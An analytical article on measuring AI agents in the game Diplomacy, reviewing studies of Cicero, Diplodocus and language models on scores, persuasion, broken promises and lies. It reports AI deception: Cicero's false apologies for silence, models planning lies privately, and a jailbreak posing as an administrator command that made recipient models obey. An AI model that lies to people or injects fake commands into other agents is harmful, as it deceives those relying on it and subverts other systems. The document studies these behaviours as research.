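Gray and colleagues tested adaptation more directly by having experts play repeatedly against six copies of the same program. The experts, Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention. Their average score was 39.1% against DipNet and 22.5% against the Blueprint, but only 5.7% against SearchBot. This suggests that SearchBot is harder to exploit, though the score may be low partly because the expert was a newcomer among six players with shared habits.

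### Three similar scores against different crowds

SearchBot, Diplodocus and Cicero all averaged between 25% and 27% against people, but these scores don't show that they are equally strong. In the population test, SearchBot scored far lower than either version of Diplodocus. SearchBot may play better against people than against programs, but it may also have faced weaker human players.

SearchBot played strangers on a public website, where it ranked 17th of 901 no-press players. Most of these games split draws equally. Rescoring all its games by sum of squares raises its average from 26.6% to 30.9%, which is higher than either version of Diplodocus scored in its tournament. Reports of scores against people therefore need to describe those people, just as reports of population scores need to list the agents in the pool.

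Cicero's league had 82 human players, but 18 regulars, who each played at least five games with Cicero, filled 129 of the 240 human seats. Cicero's average might have been noticeably different against other regulars, and a standard error calculated from the 40 games as if each had new opponents would not account for this.

Skill is also hard to judge from so few games. Fourteen of Cicero's opponents had an average score of zero, but 13 of them played only once. Some may have been beginners, and others may have been good players who were attacked early or whose only game ended in someone else's solo win.

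### What expert players say

For the Diplodocus tournament, Bakhtin and colleagues asked three experts to review games without knowing which agent was which. Each expert reviewed seven games by each of the four agents, one game per power. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to work with.

The experts disagreed sharply about the details. One called Diplodocus-Low's play "exceptional", and another called it "very weak". They had read different games, so both descriptions may be accurate. Seven games are apparently too few for even an expert to judge an agent's strength.

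*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of stories about surprising AI behaviour, gives a longer account. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who had also worked on Cicero, recalls that Diplodocus often played Germany with fleets instead of the usual armies. This left its western border weak, but most French players didn't attack because they saw no threat in a German navy. In another game, Diplodocus played England and gave up its entire homeland, which left it unable to build new units. It later fought its way back and finished in a very strong position.

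Zijlstra also describes a game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, which players usually take as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly supported his units where they needed no help, which he read as an offer to cooperate. When he relaxed his defence, it launched a crippling attack. A table of scores would show that Italy did well, but not how its moves led him to relax his defence.

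When Cicero planned something that another player would dislike, it often sent that player no messages, because its filters tended to reject every one it could have sent. On the next turn it would often apologise for not having seen the player's message in time. Zijlstra says this worked surprisingly well, as long as Cicero didn't use the excuse repeatedly on the same person. Its score might therefore have been lower if it had played the same people for longer.

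These games also changed how Zijlstra plays. When under attack, he now pushes harder for areas that are easy to hold, such as Scandinavia and Iberia, and worries less about his home centres. He suspects that experienced players would raise their average scores by adopting Diplodocus's German opening, but he avoids it because it could ruin a game he would otherwise do well in. Dharna and colleagues attribute the difference to the agents' training, which rewards a high average score but not consistency.

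The results against people show that both agents played strongly, but not that either is better than the best humans. Dharna and colleagues describe both agents as superhuman, but Zijlstra's examples support the weaker claim that the agents found good ideas experts had overlooked.

### General-purpose models

No one appears to have published a counted series of Diplomacy games between people and a current general-purpose language model. Duffy and colleagues used copies of another model as opponents, and Xu and colleagues tested DipLLM only against other programs. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label the negotiation tactics in a large set of games between people. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) studies Cicero's communication in further games with people, but Cicero is a specialised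 system.

The nearest evidence comes from So Long Sucker, a different game of betrayal. In early 2026, a website of the same name let the public play it against three language models. People won 88.4% of 605 completed games, compared with the 25% expected of an average player. In earlier games among models alone, Gemini won 70% of the most complex ones, partly by inventing institutions to manipulate its opponents.

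The 88.4% is probably too high. Visitors started 6,047 sessions, about ten for every completed game, and people who were losing may have been more likely to leave. Still, models that could fool one another seem to have had much less success fooling people, so rankings from games between models may not hold once people join.

A similar test in Diplomacy would need roughly 120 to 190 games to distinguish a model whose true average against people was 20% from an average player, depending on how much the model's results vary. Each game would take six people up to two hours, so the test could require about 1,400 to 2,300 hours of human play.

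## Does a high score show skill at negotiating, or honesty?

An agent playing France could have finished a game with 12 centres by guessing its neighbours' moves well, by talking England into attacking Germany, or by promising Italy peace and then taking Italy's home centres. The final board, and therefore every score calculated from it, can be the same in all three cases.

Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by removing messages to see whether scores change, and by comparing players' messages with their orders.

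### Taking the messages away

Cicero's good results against people could come from its planning program, its messages or both. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tested how much the messages matter when Cicero plays copies of itself. They ran 180 games and stopped each one after 14 movement turns, or seven game years. In each game, only three of the seven powers, chosen at random, could send messages.

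The three powers wrote ordinary English in 60 of the games. In another 60, only messages about moves and other game actions got through. In the last 60, they sent random messages from old games, which looked like conversation but had no relevant content.

Sending only messages about game actions worked best, but it added just 0.2 centres compared with sending random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. The experiment can't rule out a gain of 0.9 centres, which would still be useful because the average player holds just under five. Copies of Cicero may also need fewer words to cooperate than people do.

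Duffy and colleagues tested general-purpose models in games without messages. They had noticed that the other powers stayed on good terms with o3 even when it had a large army, but much less so with Kimi-K2. They suspected that these good relations were holding o3 back, because it was reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, o3 should benefit more than Kimi-K2 when nobody can negotiate.

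They therefore ran the same benchmark without messages. o3's lead over Kimi-K2 was 3.1 points of Game Score (p = 0.021), compared with 0.65 points in the games with messages (p = 0.79). Only the lead without messages is statistically significant, which seems to support the idea. But each p-value tests a lead against zero, so they don't show whether the two leads differ from each other.

The standard errors in this table are estimates worked out from the p-values:

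| | o3's lead | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without messages | 3.1 | 1.3 | 0.021 |
| With messages | 0.65 | 2.5 | 0.79 |
| Difference between the two leads | 2.45 | 2.8 | 0.38 |

The last row tests whether messages changed o3's lead. If they made no difference, the two leads would still differ by at least this much about 38% of the time. The lead without messages is significant partly because those games were less noisy. With the standard error from the games with messages, a 3.1-point lead would have a p-value of about 0.2.

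Reliably detecting a true difference of 2.45 points would take about 200 games per model in each setting, ten times as many as in the benchmark. Even then, the cause would be uncertain, because removing messages also shortens the prompts and silences the six opponents, and either change could help one model more than the other. Counting how often o3 passes up a centre that it could take from an ally would test the explanation more directly.

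### Cicero among people who expected it

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games between Cicero and people. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. In total, people took 69 seats and Cicero took 99. Unlike the opponents in Cicero's league, these people knew that a program was playing. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that an important question was how much the model deceives.

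Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It filled 59% of the seats, so if everyone had played equally well, its copies would have won about 14 games between them. They would have had about a 1% chance of winning 20 or more, so Cicero very probably had an advantage. It also averaged more centres than people did with every power, by between 0.2 centres as Italy and 6.9 as Austria.

These results don't show how much of the advantage came from tactics, since copies of Cicero may also cooperate better with each other than with people. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned five to ten more games in which Cicero could send people only messages about moves, to test whether messages contributed. This is the right comparison, but with ten games, the standard error on a win rate of 83% would be about 12 percentage points, so they could detect only a very large effect.

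The study measured persuasion directly in the 24 games. Before each round of negotiation, human players entered the orders they planned to give, and the software recorded Cicero's plans. A message counted as persuasive if it suggested an order that the recipient had not planned but then gave. For example, if Germany planned to send a fleet to the North Sea, but England suggested Sweden and Germany sent the fleet there, England's message counted as persuasive.

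A program did the counting by translating each message into a structured list of actions. It also looked for *broken commitments*, where a player says it will give an order and then doesn't.

| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.8% |
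| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

People and Cicero each attempted persuasion in about 8% of their messages, but people were about twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other people. This is the best evidence that Cicero wins without being an especially good negotiator.

However, the cause may be that people discounted anything they thought a program had written, rather than the messages themselves. Players guessed which opponents were Cicero, and by the end of the game their guesses had an average *F-score* of 0.81 out of 1, a measure that combines the share of Ciceros they found with the share of their accusations that were right. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people can identify Cicero reliably. But Cicero held most of the other seats, so a player who accused all six opponents would also have scored about 0.8, if the F-score was calculated in the usual way.

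Cicero also wrote about 205 messages per seat in each game, compared with 107 for people. It made more attempts, so a lower success rate per attempt doesn't necessarily mean that it changed fewer orders.

In a survey after the games, about half the respondents disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AI players, compared with 31% for other players. An agent that people find hard to plan with may win a board game but would be a poor partner in a task that depends on cooperation.

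### What makes a message persuasive?

Duffy and colleagues tested persuasion without playing full games. They set up a position in game year 1920 in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve those relationships in a single negotiation phase. They told it which of six methods to use in each trial, and ran 20 trials of each method. Copies of Mistral-Small played the other powers, and an attempt counted as a success if a power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy.

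Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy hardly worked. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, and sincere apologies also did better than reasoned argument. The sixth method, a *jailbreak*, succeeded 31% of the time. It was a message written to look like an administrator's command, which told the recipient to obey Turkey and reply "Yes, my liege".

GPT-4.1-mini noticeably shifted the other powers only with the jailbreak, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most persuasive. These results apply to one rather small recipient model, which had no instructions about resisting such commands. The test also measured only the change in rating, so it doesn't show whether the other powers stopped attacking Turkey. Still, it suggests that a model could win games between language models with a trick that few people would fall for.

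Li and colleagues looked for a link between negotiation and success in games between people. They used the model Qwen3-8B to label messages from about 4,000 online games with eight tactics, such as discussing moves, giving reasons, building rapport and apologising. They had first compared several models' labels with those of three experts on 128 messages. Agreement was good for apologies and compliments but weaker for personal thoughts.

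All eight tactics correlated positively with gaining centres in the same year. The correlations ranged from 0.13 for sharing personal thoughts to 0.24 for discussing moves, so no single tactic accounts for more than about 6% of the variation in gains. Statistical models that used the tactics to predict whether a player would do well were right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a simple baseline.

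The link between the tactics players use in their messages and winning is real but modest, and its direction is unclear. A player who is gaining centres has more units to discuss and more neighbours who want a deal, and players who write more use more of every tactic. Li and colleagues adjusted for message length and found that eventual winners used more tactics than losers who held the same number of centres. That makes it less likely that a strong position explains the whole link, but two players with six centres are still not equally placed if only one has reliable allies.

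Li and colleagues asked three language models to write the next message in 1,000 negotiations from human games. The models used a different mix of tactics from people. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which had trained mainly on mathematical and coding problems, differed most. Further training on 18,420 messages from players who had gained centres brought the models closer to the human mix.

Nobody had these retrained models play full games, so it isn't known whether they would score higher. Their messages may sound more like a successful player's without being backed by good orders. None of the eight tactics measures honesty either, since a player can build rapport with a neighbour whether it wants a lasting alliance or plans to attack next spring.

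### Broken promises and lies

Duffy and colleagues counted the promises broken by four models playing France, with eight games per model. One copy of GPT-4o read the messages and picked out a promise. If it found several, it kept the one it was most confident about. A second copy compared this promise with France's orders in the same phase.

The table gives the share of promises broken. The overall figures for Qwen3 and Mistral-Small are estimates that weight the rate for each type of promise by how often the model made that type.

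| Model | Overall | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To attack together | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.2% | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | about 44% | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | about 46% | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 51.2% | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

These rates are not directly comparable with the much lower rate of about 1% for Cicero and its opponents. Duffy and colleagues divide by the number of promises, while Wongkamjan and colleagues divide by the number of messages, most of which contain no promise.

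The models break promises at different rates partly because they make different kinds of promises. Nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises were to attack together, a type all four models usually broke, while Gemini 2.5 Flash most often promised neutrality. If every model had made the four types of promise equally often, Gemini would have broken 39% of its promises, Qwen3 49%, Mistral-Small 52% and Kimi-K2 53%. Gemini would still be the most reliable, but Mistral-Small and Kimi-K2 would be almost level.

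Duffy and colleagues suggest that models keep promises that require little sacrifice and break those that would limit their freedom. A simpler explanation for at least part of this pattern is that some of the apparent betrayals may be mistakes. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, as many models often did. To keep a promise of support, it has to remember the promise and write a correct order that the harness doesn't list.

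The judges are another source of error. On a sample of 50 messages, three copies of GPT-4o with different randomness settings agreed 84% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since judges who give the same answer most of the time will often match. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Duffy and colleagues report a kappa of 0.5, which implies chance agreement of about 68%. The judges' agreement was therefore halfway between chance and perfect, which researchers usually call moderate. Copies of one model may make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that they were right. Comparing their labels with those of experienced players would test their accuracy.

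The program that searched for Cicero's broken commitments was checked against an expert's reading of 4,792 messages. The expert found 28 broken commitments. The program caught 20 of them but also raised 19 false alarms, so about half its detections were wrong, often because it had misread an ordinary sentence as a promise. If false alarms are equally common for people and Cicero, the true ratio of people's broken commitments to Cicero's is higher than the table suggests. If the program misreads people more often because their style is looser, false alarms may account for part of the gap.

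Even a correctly identified broken promise may not be a lie, because a player can promise a move sincerely and then change plans when a third player threatens an attack. Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore asked people to mark their own lies as they sent them. People marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies (about 5.3%) and 45 of their messages to other people (about 2.0%), so they lied to Cicero between two and three times as often per message.

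These marks hardly overlap with an outside observer's judgments. In four of the games, an expert judged 16 of the people's messages to be lies, but the senders had marked only three of those. The senders had also marked 72 messages that the expert accepted as honest. Many lies in Diplomacy are about alliances rather than particular orders. If Italy falsely tells Turkey that it wants to work together, no single order will prove that it lied.

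The recipients were no better at identifying lies. People suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's, although Cicero seems to have broken fewer commitments. They suspected 162 messages from other people, and the senders said five of those were lies. A random selection of 162 messages would have included about three. An agent's reputation for dishonesty among its opponents is therefore weak evidence that it lies.

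With language models, researchers can look for the intention to deceive in the model's private plans. *When Agents Lie* (2026) had three models play six repeated games in which each player planned in private, announced what it would do, and then acted. In the games with the most deception, the private plan already included the deception in more than 90% of broken announcements. A model's rate of planned deception depended on the game, so a model that keeps its word in one setting may lie in another where lying gives it an advantage.

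The harness that Duffy and colleagues built would allow a similar check, because each model records, before it writes its orders, whether it intends to keep its agreements. A recorded intention to break a promise is much better evidence of a lie than a missing support order. The notes may be incomplete, though, and a model may decide what to do only when it writes its orders.

A Diplomacy player can win without lying. Some other games make lying easier to study by assigning it to one side. In Blood on the Clocktower, the game Patel used, the evil team has to bluff to protect its leader, so a model's win rate on that team is some evidence of its skill at deception.

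The available Diplomacy results don't suggest that a high score requires dishonesty or rules it out. Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have Game Scores too close to tell apart, but one broke its promises most often of the four models tested, and the other least often. Cicero outscored its human opponents and apparently broke fewer commitments than they did.

### When peace can pay

Players can't all do well at once in the ordinary game, so a score can't show whether an agent is good at finding deals that help everyone. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) changes three rules to make such deals possible:

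1. After each winter, a player earns one *welfare point* for every centre it owns beyond the number of its units.
2. The game ends after a fixed number of years, even if somebody reaches 18 centres.
3. Each player tries to earn as many welfare points as it can, and nobody wins outright.

A player with five centres and five units earns nothing that year. With only one unit, it earns four points, but its centres are poorly defended. All seven players can do well if they disarm together, but each is then tempted to rearm and attack.

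The paper proves that peace can be stable on a simplified map with at least six players. Each player takes one unowned centre and then disbands all their units. If anyone attacks, the others rebuild and take the attacker's centres. Disarming earlier earns everyone more points but leaves more time for a surprise attack, so the players must be able to organise a joint response.

The main measure of cooperation is *Nash welfare*, which multiplies the seven players' average yearly points together and takes the seventh root to return to the scale of one player's points. If all seven earn 2 points a year, the result is 2. If six earn 3 and one earns nothing, the result is 0 even though the total is higher, so a group can't score well by sacrificing one player.

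Among models from 2023, only GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did better than players that chose random orders. In these tests, copies of each model played together in five games, each lasting ten game years.

High welfare among copies of a model could reflect skilful cooperation or mere trust. The researchers therefore measured *exploitability*, how much a player gains by turning on the others. Their exploiter first played like GPT-4. Once the other players were down to ten units, or after three years, it switched to orders from a trained no-press agent and attacked. When it had more than ten centres, or two years were left, it disarmed again to collect points.

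If Austria normally earned 2 points a year but 3 as an exploiter, its gain would be 1 point a year. When two players worked together to exploit the others, the researchers counted the smaller of their gains.

A single exploiter could profit from the trust of the other six players. They often disarmed while a neighbour was plainly preparing to attack, failed to organise a common defence, and kept describing the exploiter as peaceful long after it began taking their supply centres. The exploiter needed little skill at deception, because the agent that chose its attacks could not write messages.

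Adding a second exploiter lowered the measured gain, since the two had to share what they took. The size of these gains is uncertain because each set of exploiters played only one game.

Players also took far fewer centres from one another than the same kind of agents did in the ordinary game. This shows that the models responded to the new rules, but not that they had become better at cooperating. Capturing centres is the aim of the ordinary game, but only one way to earn points in the variant.
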